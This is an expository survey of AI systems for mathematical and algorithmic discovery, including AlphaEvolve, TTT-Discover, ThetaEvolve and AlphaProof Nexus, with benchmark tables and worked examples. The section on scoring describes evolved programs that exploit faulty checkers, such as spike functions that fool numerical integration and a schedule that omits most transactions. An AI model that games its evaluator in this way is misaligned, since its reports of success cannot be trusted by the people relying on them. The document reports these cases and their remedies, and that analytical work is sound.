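The record lasted about two months. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm with exponent 9/4 (2.25), an improvement roughly 750 times as large as the previous one. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) soon gave an explicit version. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page paper claiming that no algorithm can achieve a lower exponent. If its proof holds, the long-standing conjecture that $\omega = 2$ is false. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the machine-checked version covers only part of the proof.

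The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* that an unreleased OpenAI model produced most of the work, and that outside researchers have not yet reviewed the lower bound. Under this bound, multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. For $n = 4$ that is only 12, so even if the bound is correct, it leaves open whether multiplying $4 \times 4$ matrices of ordinary numbers requires 48 multiplications. The bound would also not make existing chips faster.

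### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Matrix multiplication was one of many mathematical tests. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other problems, most of them suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. It matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. In November 2025 Georgiev and colleagues, who include both mathematicians, published a longer study of 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. Some of the improvements are:

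| Problem | Better is | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 |
| Lowest peak of an autoconvolution | Lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| How closely an autoconvolution can resemble a flat block | Higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| Difference bases | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |

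The second row shows how AlphaEvolve usually worked. The task is to choose a probability distribution on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4 so that the sum of two independent draws from it has a density with the lowest possible peak. A uniform distribution gives a triangular density with a peak of 2. The density $1/\sqrt{2x + 1/2}$ gives a peak of $\pi/2 \approx 1.571$, which mathematicians once thought was the best possible. Step functions found by numerical search had lowered this to 1.50992, and a theorem shows that no distribution can go below 1.28.

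AlphaEvolve used *search mode* to find the step function instead of writing it directly. In this mode, each evolved program is a search algorithm that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. One slow call to a language model can start a search through millions of candidates. Programs that explore widely tend to do best early on, and programs that make fine adjustments do best later. AlphaEvolve's first published peak was 1.5053, which it lowered to 1.5032 after the team told it about a Newton-type method from the literature.

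The cheapest way to beat the old record on this problem was to run a small model many times, for a few dollars in total. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a large one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. On a harder problem, the small model never found the best constructions.

Competition from other methods also helped. On the third problem in the table, AlphaEvolve first reached 0.8962, and then the mathematicians Boyer and Li reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it also started using gradients. Its final step function has 50,000 pieces.

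### From a pattern to a formal proof

Because a record for one size doesn't give a general formula, AlphaEvolve has a *generaliser mode*, in which it evolves a program that must produce a good construction for every size. The program's score is an average over many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was more likely to find a general rule when they showed it solutions only for small sizes.

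They used this mode on Kakeya sets over finite fields. The setting is a grid whose coordinates are the numbers 0 to $p-1$, for a prime $p$, with arithmetic modulo $p$. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. On the 3×3 grid, seven of the nine points are enough. Without (2,1) and (2,2), the grid still contains a vertical line, a horizontal line and a line in each diagonal direction. The points (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) form one of the diagonals because lines wrap around the edge.

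In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

$$\tfrac14 p^3 + \tfrac78 p^2 - \tfrac18$$

points, for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For $p = 5$ that is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, so the improvement is only in the smaller terms.

AlphaEvolve supplied a program and evidence from many primes, but no proof. Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, Google's reasoning model, which derived the formula and proved it. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof then turned the written proof into a complete Lean proof. This last step worked only because the proof was elementary, though long, and mathlib already contained everything the proof needed.

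The same process stopped earlier in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle, and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes. The mathematicians checked the proof by hand. They also found that the construction matched one in the literature except on a three-dimensional slice, although they had not given AlphaEvolve that paper.

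For the related Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse. The mathematicians simplified it themselves and improved on the previous best bound, a result Tao presented in a separate paper.

### Hints and failures

AlphaEvolve's results depended a lot on what the user told it. In one experiment on two-dimensional Nikodym sets over a field with $q$ elements, where $q$ is a square, it found only sets that leave out on the order of $q \log q$ points. When the team ran it again and told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, but not how to do it, AlphaEvolve eventually matched the known result. On difference bases, it failed to beat the record until the team showed it code for a classical construction, so the improvement in the table owes a lot to that code.

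AlphaEvolve had more difficulty finding general rules than solving single cases. The Kakeya needle problem is to slide $n$ thin triangles, each pointing in a slightly different direction, so that together they cover as little area as possible. For fixed $n$, AlphaEvolve beat a construction by the mathematician Keich within five to ten steps of evolution. When it had to write one rule for all $n$, its programs did worse than Keich's construction as $n$ grew. They became competitive only after the team suggested his construction as a starting point.

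The method also cannot prove that something is impossible. Finding 593 spheres that touch a central one proves that 593 is possible, but mathematicians' proof that 869 is impossible had to cover every arrangement, and no scoring program can test them all. Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve is best at constructions that need the right combination of known ideas, and probably unsuitable where progress needs a new idea.

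### Programs that exploit the scoring

AlphaEvolve optimizes the score it is given, even when that means exploiting errors in the scoring program. In the first problem of the 67-problem study, the goal was to find a function whose minimum overlap with shifted copies of itself is large. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose any function and scored it by numerical integration, which samples the function at a limited number of points. Every run eventually produced a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

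Narrow spikes are one way this can happen. Suppose the integration samples a function every 0.01 units, and the function has a spike of height 100 and width 0.0001 at one of the sampled points. The program treats the spike as 0.01 wide and adds 1 to the total, although the spike's true area is 0.01. Constraint checks can fail in the same way. A program that tests whether a function is non-negative only at whole numbers will accept $\cos(2\pi x)$, which is 1 at every whole number and −1 halfway between them.

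The remedy is to allow only candidates that the computer can score exactly. The team recommends step functions with bounded heights and fixed widths, which it used successfully on the autoconvolution problems. Language models are weaker checkers, and some evolved programs exploited unreliable answers from cheap models used in scoring.

Scores also need to reflect partial progress. In one problem, the aim is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Counting the touching pairs gives no credit for pairs that almost touch, so the team scored the distances between the cylinders instead, and the search became faster and more successful. The sphere problem used a similar score, in which two spheres with centres 1.9 apart instead of the required 2 add a penalty of 0.1. When the total penalty is below about $10^{-20}$, a separate mathematical result guarantees that an exact arrangement exists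 nearby.

### Uses at Google and elsewhere

Google uses AlphaEvolve on its own software and chips. Its data centres assign each incoming job to a machine, and a machine that runs out of memory can be left with processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks the available machines. If a job would take a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processors and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

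$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 16 GB free has fractions of 0.5 and 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 5 processors and 40 GB free has fractions of 0.8 and 0.2 and scores −5.25. The rule picks the first machine because its score is higher. The second machine would have been left with 32 GB of free memory and only one processor to use it.

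Google tested the rule on a simulator with recent data that AlphaEvolve had not seen, then deployed it everywhere. Later measurements showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning because its rule performed better and because engineers can read and debug its few lines of code and predict what they will do.

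The table lists Google's own figures for this and other uses, taken from Novikov and colleagues and from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year.

| Use | Gain | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | 2025 |
| Code that multiplies matrices in Gemini's training | 23% faster; total training time down 1% | 2025 |
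| FlashAttention, a core routine of language models, on GPUs | 32% faster | 2025 |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | 2026 |
| Neural network that plans power flow in electricity grids | Feasible plans up from 14% to over 88% | 2026 |
| Circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor | Error 10 times lower | 2026 |
| Spanner, Google's database system | 20% less extra writing to storage | 2026 |

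The gains in chip design are harder to judge. In 2025 AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, but software that Google uses later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the chip would have had it anyway. The 2026 report describes a second circuit, which Google built into its next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, calls it counterintuitive and efficient, but the report gives no measurements for it.

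In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, quote results from companies that had tried it. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after about 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks. The retailer Coolblue reduced the error of its demand forecasts by over 5% after about 200 iterations. Google selected and published these figures, which come from the customers and sometimes vary. Google's May report gives a 10% gain in accuracy for the advertising company WPP, while WPP's own statement in July gives 5–10%, depending on the use.

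A laboratory at Old Dominion University reported that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a 1990s formula for death rates in old age without drawing on the literature. Its independence from the literature is doubtful, because Gemini, the language model AlphaEvolve uses, could well have learned the published formula in training.

Other groups have adapted or copied AlphaEvolve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to a method of computing on encrypted data. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source program, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

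Defining the problem can be most of the work of using AlphaEvolve. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a mathematical problem, where the score is often a short formula. But experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions.

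## What the evolutionary loop contributes: baselines and test-time training, 2025 to 2026

AlphaEvolve's results depend on a strong language model, a database of scored programs and a carefully prepared problem, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In Novikov and colleagues' tests, AlphaEvolve did worse when every edit started from the initial program, which shows that building on earlier programs helps. The tests don't show that this requires islands, several models and a diverse database. In 2026 several groups compared evolutionary systems with much simpler methods on equal budgets. Others began training the model's weights on the problem during the search, which FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't do.

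### Sampling without evolution

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares two baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The first baseline samples many independent programs from the model and keeps the best. The second, *sequential conditioned sampling*, generates a batch of programs, includes a random few that ran successfully in the prompt for the next batch, and repeats. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs in its prompts.

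Each method had a $20 budget for calls to Gemini 2.5 models on each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling won two, tied two and lost five. Both baselines took one to three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so a difference of one or two problems could be luck. The $20 budget also limits the conclusion. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that touch a central one in 11 dimensions, and none of the three methods got past 438.

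The same study tested searches for *scaffolds*, programs that coordinate several calls to a language model, on questions from the AIME competition. The searches chose scaffolds by scores from only three evaluations, which vary a lot by chance, so they tended to pick scaffolds that had scored well by luck. The chosen scaffolds all did worse on new questions than a simple majority vote among the model's answers.

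### How much depends on the set-up

Changing the problem's formulation helped more than changing the search. In one of the nine problems, an uncertainty inequality from Fourier analysis, the goal is to find the lowest possible bound. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered more functions and could optimise them more easily. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

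The prompt also affects the results. In one circle-packing problem, the aim is to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt includes the best known value and several hints about the arrangement. ShinkaEvolve found its best published packing in all three runs with that prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that contained little more than the problem.

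A good starting program can account for most of the gain from an evolutionary loop. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, reports ten new records for packing between 101 and 114 circles, for $27.72 in model costs. The loop keeps a single program and asks Claude Fable 5.1 to rewrite it. According to Sander's table, however, the starting program had beaten all ten records before the model made any changes, so the old records were evidently easy to beat. The model's edits then added about 1% to the total, less than a quarter of the overall gain.

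### Building on the best program

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) describes an even simpler search that stores only the current program. In each round, a model with fixed weights proposes 64 or 512 edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as high.

With 512 edits per round, Hill Sampling took 14 rounds and under five hours on eight H100 GPUs to beat the best published circle packing, by less than 0.00000001. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem it reached 0.380898 after 70 rounds, slightly better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets, it did no better than independent sampling, and all the methods stalled at about 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. In a separate run with a different model, Beck and colleagues added a hint that the best known solution spreads its numbers thinly over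 a huge range, and the score rose to 99%.

They also tried adding standard parts of evolutionary search on the Erdős problem, but keeping several top programs, choosing unusual ones, evolving separate populations and showing the model the output of its code all failed to help. These tests used three runs per method and a different model for each problem, so they could have missed small effects.

A larger comparison supports the idea that revision matters more than the archive. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave every method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, about four dollars' worth, on each of 40 past programming contests from the ALE-Bench benchmark. Contestants write programs for optimisation problems with no known exact solution. The table gives average scores over three runs.

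| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent programs, best one kept | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, in the team's own version | 27 | 1,402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| Short chains of six revisions, each from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve: short chains, most starting from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

ShinkaEvolve tested few programs because examples from its archive filled almost half of each program-writing prompt. With twice the tokens it tested 47, but scored 108 points below FlashEvolve under the team's own scoring rules. Independent sampling tested the most programs and never improved any of them. The short chains did best, whether they started from scratch or from the best program so far.

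The gaps were smaller elsewhere. With Gemini 3 Flash, five methods finished within 42 points of each other, and FlashEvolve's lead over independent sampling was not statistically clear on either of the other two benchmarks. The team built its own versions of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve (an open-source copy of AlphaEvolve), so the original systems might do better.

Other evidence favours building on earlier candidates over starting again. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports 1,750 short searches for prompts and small programs, with at most 12 evaluations each. Editing the best candidate so far raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points over always editing the original. Most of the tasks have hidden rules that can be learned only from error messages, which favours a method that accumulates what it learns. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, a 2026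 paper on programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, evolution kept finding better programs over 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after the first few.

### When a population might help

Most of these experiments tested at most a few hundred programs per problem, and populations may need more than that to help. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) varied the size of the program database with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A database of 70 programs improved faster at first but made little progress after about 20,000 programs had been generated, while a database of 10,000 kept improving. FunSearch, which generates millions of programs, also did worse without its islands. However, Hill Sampling's best Erdős run generated nearly 36,000 programs without any population.

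The amount of search can even change which system looks best. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran OpenEvolve and two newer systems, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. Each system ran 40 times per task for 200 iterations with GPT-5 mini. The team then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any smaller number of runs and iterations. On a task about broadcasting data cheaply between cloud services, EvoX came last with one run per system and first with 40.

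The best way to divide a budget also varied. On a scheduling task for language-model servers, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations each, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Papers often compare systems on one to three runs, so their rankings are weak evidence of which system is better.

More runs also give a search more chances to exploit a faulty checker. In a task of scheduling database transactions, the scoring program never checked that a schedule included every transaction. AdaEvolve's top-scoring program scheduled one transaction out of every 100 and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. Only two of its 40 runs found this trick.

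### ThetaEvolve: training the model during the search

When a model's weights stay fixed, a search can only improve the model's next prompt. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 also train the model on the programs it writes. One of them, EvoTune (by Šurina, Mansouri and colleagues), continuously refines the model with reinforcement learning on solutions from evolutionary search, according to Beck and colleagues.

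ThetaEvolve trains an 8-billion-parameter model on one problem at a time. At each step it picks 32 programs from its database and samples 16 edits of each from the model, for 512 new programs. The reward is a program's score, rescaled on some problems where good scores lie close together. GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, then makes the better edits more likely.

Most changes to a near-record program make it worse, so a model could get a good reward by returning a strong program unchanged. ThetaEvolve therefore gives a reward of −0.3 to any reply that repeats a stored program. It also gives −0.4 to a reply with no edit, −0.2 to a program that produces no solution and −0.1 to one whose solution is invalid.

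Wang, Su and colleagues tested this model on four problems, with three runs per problem. Training improved the average result on all four, even though the searches with training ran for 65 steps and those without ran for 100. The differences were small. On one autoconvolution problem where lower is better, for example, the averages were 1.521 with training and 1.549 without.

In a further test, the team took a smaller model trained on circle packing and used it, without more training, to search on other problems. It improved faster than the original model, so some of what it learned was general. In another test, training always started from the initial program, and the results were worse than searching with the database and no training. The model is very unlikely to write an advanced solution in one attempt, so it has to learn from a series of small improvements.

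### TTT-Discover: training for one exceptional result

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* introduces TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) designed around the fact that a discovery needs only one excellent program. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, and a model can do that by writing safe programs that never set a record. TTT-Discover instead maximises

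$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the program the model starts from, $a$ is its reply, $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. When $\beta$ is small, this is close to maximising the average reward, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches maximising the highest reward. In training, each reply gets a weight of $e^{\beta R}$ divided by the average of $e^{\beta R}$ over the group, minus 1.

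Suppose four replies score 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The table compares their weights under GRPO and under this objective with $\beta = 10$.

| Reward | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.60 | −0.06 | +0.71 | +0.96 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | −1.00 | −0.95 | +0.06 | +1.89 |

GRPO reinforces the two best replies almost equally, while the new objective concentrates on the best one. TTT-Discover adjusts $\beta$ for each starting program, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one gives almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original weights.

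To choose the next starting program, TTT-Discover uses a version of PUCT:

$$\text{score}(s) = Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the highest reward of any program written from $s$, or the reward of $s$ itself if the search has not used it yet. $P(s)$ is larger for programs that rank higher by reward. $n(s)$ is the number of uses of $s$ and its descendants, and $T$ is the total for all programs. Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has used program X nine times, with a best reward of 1.0, but has never used program Y, which has a reward of 0.9. If their priors are 2/3 and 1/3, X scores 1.21 and Y scores 1.95, so the search uses Y next.

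A run has 50 training steps. At each step, the model writes 64 new programs from each of eight starting programs, for a total of 25,600 per run. A run with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, costs about $500.

### Results on the same problems

The next table compares results on three of AlphaEvolve's problems. AlphaEvolve's figures are the later ones from Georgiev and colleagues. Lower values are better in the first two columns, and higher values are better in the last. ThetaEvolve's figure for the autoconvolution peak comes from a run that did not start from AlphaEvolve's solution.

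| Method | Model | Erdős's minimum overlap | Peak of an autoconvolution | Flatness of an autoconvolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| ThetaEvolve | 8 billion parameters | – | 1.50681 | 0.9468 |
| TTT-Discover | 8 billion parameters | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| Best of 25,600 independent programs | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
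| Hill Sampling | gpt-oss-20b | 0.380882 | – | – |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover beat AlphaEvolve on two of the three problems. Mathematicians gave AlphaEvolve suggestions on the second, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they never intervened in the optimisation. When ThetaEvolve started from AlphaEvolve's solution to that problem, it improved the peak slightly, to 1.50313. OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of space before finishing a reply, so its row in the table probably understates what it can do.

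The comparison does not isolate the effect of test-time training, because the models differ. On the Erdős problem, even the best of 25,600 independent programs beat AlphaEvolve, and Hill Sampling, with a much smaller model and no test-time training, came within 0.000006 of TTT-Discover.

Training made a bigger difference in writing GPU kernels, the routines that run on graphics chips. TTT-Discover's kernel for an operation in the protein-folding program AlphaFold took 2,198 microseconds on an A100 chip, while the best human entry in a public contest took 4,531. In a second contest, its kernels were no faster than the best human ones. The team also removed parts of the method on the first problem, with these results on an H100 chip:

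| Training | Starting program | Fastest kernel, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always the initial one | 5,352 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | Always the initial one | 5,274 |
| None | Chosen by PUCT | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Chosen by PUCT | 1,986 |
| TTT-Discover's objective | Chosen by PUCT | 1,203 |

The best human kernel took 1,371 microseconds in the same test. Most of the gain came from building on earlier programs, and training helped only when combined with this. The training objective also mattered, since training for average reward added almost nothing. However, these are single runs on one problem.

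### When training hurts

With small budgets, training can do worse than sampling. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, which had already trained on similar tasks, on five GPU-kernel tasks, with 320 programs per method across all five. Before further training, 53.3% of the model's programs were correct and faster than the baseline. After one to five more training steps, the best version's rate was 30.6%. Sampling 64 independent programs per task without further training produced at least one correct, faster program for every task.

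Barnes's explanation is that training makes the model repeat mediocre solutions that happened to work early on, so it stops writing the rarer, better ones. A second result, from a small sample, fits this explanation. Among correct programs, choosing the one to which the model assigned the lowest probability succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the one with the highest. Apart from budget, Barnes's method differs from TTT-Discover in that it trained on all five tasks together, used GRPO, and did not build on earlier programs.

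Beck and colleagues saw the same tension with *evolution strategies*, a training method that adds random noise to many copies of a model and moves the weights towards the copies that score well. On circle packing, it raised the average score but lowered the best one. Adding it to Hill Sampling did not improve results on the Erdős problem.

One response, CURIO (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), rewards the model for exploring. It adds a small network that learns to predict how the language model's internal state will change with each word. Where the prediction is poor and the model did not choose its most probable word, CURIO adjusts the training signal to favour more surprising choices. Compared with TTT-Discover's objective alone, CURIO improved the average of three runs on five of six mathematical problems and produced more varied code.

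### How close this comes to AlphaZero

TTT-Discover trains its policy network on the results of its search, as AlphaZero does and FunSearch does not. It also uses a form of PUCT to choose where to search next, but it has no value network, and its PUCT priors come from the ranking of past programs instead of a network. AlphaZero averages the values found below a move because an opponent will reply to it, whereas TTT-Discover keeps the maximum because a good program remains available once the search has found it.

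Training also serves a different purpose. AlphaZero needs a network that plays well from any position, while TTT-Discover trains a model on one problem solely to find the best program for it. ThetaEvolve's transfer results suggest that the trained weights may also be worth keeping.

In *RadonBench*, Xu, De Loera and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on an open geometry problem. The aim is to place 11 points with whole-number coordinates in three dimensions so that, however they are divided into two groups, the regions spanned by the groups share no whole-number point. An AlphaZero-style program with a value network placed one point at a time, and its best set of 11 had two shared points. An AlphaEvolve-style search got down to one, as did a simple local search without learning. None solved the problem, and the methods' budgets and search ranges differed.

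Both ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover need a score that shows gradual improvement. Lean gives no such score, so AlphaProof's test-time reinforcement learning trains on variants of the problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues name problems with sparse or yes-or-no rewards as the most important direction for extending TTT-Discover.

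## Open research problems in 2026

Lean gives no gradual score, so AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind published in May 2026, uses a language model to rank unfinished Lean proofs against each other and guide an evolutionary search. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran it on hundreds of unsolved problems (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026), and the work appeared in *Science* in October. By then OpenAI and Anthropic were using general language models to settle far more famous problems, though they revealed much less about their methods.

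### Four agents

AlphaProof Nexus starts from a Lean file that states a theorem, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the proof. The user marks the blocks of the file that the agent may edit, and can also mark a value for the agent to choose, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. DeepMind built four versions of the agent.

| Agent | Can call AlphaProof | Shares a population of unfinished proofs |
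|---|---|---|
| A (basic) | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D (full) | Yes | Yes |

Agent A is a plain agentic loop. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean compiles it after every edit, and the error messages go back to the model. If the proof still has gaps when a session ends, the model writes what it has learned as a comment in the file, and the next session starts from that file alone. A separate program checks that the agent has not altered the theorem or added a new axiom. Several copies can run at once without communicating, and all stop when one finds a proof.

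Agent B can also send the gaps to AlphaProof. A proof goes directly into the file, while a disproof shows the model that its plan contains a false step. DeepMind typically limited these tree searches to 400 simulations and left out test-time reinforcement learning, to save computation for the language model.

Agents C and D add a database of unfinished proofs, called *sketches*, in the style of AlphaEvolve. Each session revises one sketch and sees two others for inspiration. To score the sketches, a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks seven of them at a time. Its instructions say that a gap is acceptable if it covers a routine step, but not if it hides the main idea of the proof. A sketch with routine gaps should rank above one that has no gaps but leads nowhere. A statistical model turns the rankings into a strength $\lambda$ for each sketch, and then into an Elo rating:

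$$\text{Elo} = 1200 + 400\log_{10}\lambda$$

A sketch ten times as strong as another is rated 400 points higher and, under the statistical model, should rank higher in ten of every eleven comparisons on average.

To pick the next sketch to revise, the search keeps the 64 with the highest ratings and uses a form of PUCT:

$$\text{score}(s) = q(s) + 0.2\,\frac{\sqrt{V}}{v(s)+1}$$

Here $q(s)$ is the rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, $v(s)$ is the number of times the search has picked the sketch, and $V$ is the total for all 64 sketches. Unlike AlphaZero's rule, this rule has no prior from a policy network. Suppose there are only three sketches, with ratings of 1,520, 1,505 and 1,480, and the search has picked them 60, 2 and 2 times. Their scores are 1.03, 1.16 and 0.53, so the search picks the second one next.

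Like AlphaZero's value network, the ratings evaluate a proof before it is finished. But the ranking model does not learn from the proofs' outcomes, and the search does not change any model's weights.

### Problem 125, from plan to proof

One of the problems that agent D solved comes from Paul Erdős and his collaborators and had been open since 1996. Let $A$ be the numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, ...), and let $B$ be the corresponding numbers in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, ...). The question is whether the set of sums $a + b$, with $a$ in $A$ and $b$ in $B$, has positive *lower density*. The lower density of a set is the smallest value that its share of the numbers up to $N$ keeps approaching as $N$ grows, and the *upper density* is the largest such value.

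Tsoukalas and colleagues describe one session on this problem. The model reasoned for five minutes, chose the answer "false", and wrote a plan with four unproved steps. AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes but failed on the fourth, which contained nearly all the difficulty. The model then split that step into smaller statements. The first was that some power of 3 lies very close to some power of 4, and the second was that the sums leave gaps at that scale. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained in under three minutes.

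For example, the largest number in $A$ below $3^5 = 243$ is 121 (11111 in base 3), and the largest number in $B$ below $4^4 = 256$ is 85 (1111 in base 4). A sum of numbers no larger than these is at most 206, and any other sum is at least 243. So no sum equals any of the 36 numbers from 207 to 242.

The proof repeats this gap at ever larger scales. Take a power of 3 and a power of 4 that almost coincide, and call the smaller one $M$. Every sum $x$ below $M N_0$ has the form $x = My + c$, where $y < N_0$ is also a sum from $A$ and $B$. The remainder $c$ can take only about five sixths of the values from 0 to $M$, because numbers from $A$ contribute at most about $M/2$ to it and numbers from $B$ about $M/3$. The share of numbers up to $M N_0$ that are sums is therefore at most about five sixths of the share up to $N_0$.

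The two powers have to lie close together because their difference adds to the remainder in every block. With 243 and 256, the difference of 13 could soon fill a gap of 36 numbers. A theorem of Dirichlet guarantees pairs of powers with ratios arbitrarily close to 1. The written proof uses a factor of 0.99 instead of five sixths to be safe, and 500 repetitions then push the share below 1%. Since the share can be made arbitrarily small, the lower density is zero. Whether the upper density is positive remains open.

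### Nine of 353 Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs an online catalogue of more than 1,200 Erdős problems. By February 2026 the open-source project Formal Conjectures had stated 353 of them in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353, with up to 3,000 sessions per problem. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a few hundred dollars per solved problem.

| Problem | Posed | What the agent proved |
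|---|---|---|
| 12, two parts | 1970 | Infinite sets in which no element divides the sum of two larger ones can be surprisingly dense |
| 26, variant | 1995 | For some sequences whose reciprocals add up to infinity, adding any fixed whole number to every term leaves at least a quarter of all integers that are multiples of no term |
| 125 | 1996 | The sums described above have lower density zero |
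| 138, variant | 1981 | The differences between successive van der Waerden numbers grow without limit |
| 152 | 1994 | If all pairwise sums of a large set are different, many of the sums have no other sum next to them |
| 741, two parts | 1994 | A set whose pairwise sums have positive upper density splits into two parts with the same property; but for some sets whose sums cover every whole number, any split leaves ever longer gaps in the sums of one part |
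| 846 | 1992 | Some infinite sets of points in the plane are not a finite union of sets with no three points on a line, although half of any finite selection can always avoid such lines |

The count of nine is generous. The nine results cover seven numbered problems, and two of the results are variants of the main question, one of which Erdős never posed. In addition, the second part of problem 12 implies the first. After DeepMind shared the solutions to problem 12, someone noticed that a small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered both parts. However, several mathematicians had published partial results on the problem without noticing this.

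The solution to problem 138 is also short. The van der Waerden number $W(k)$ is the smallest $N$ for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to $N$ in red and blue contains $k$ equally spaced numbers of one colour. The agent proved that $W(k+1) \ge W(k) + k$. The proof starts with a colouring of 1 to $W(k) - 1$ that has no $k$ equally spaced numbers of one colour, and adds $k$ more numbers one at a time. Each new number is red unless that would complete $k+1$ equally spaced reds, in which case it is blue.

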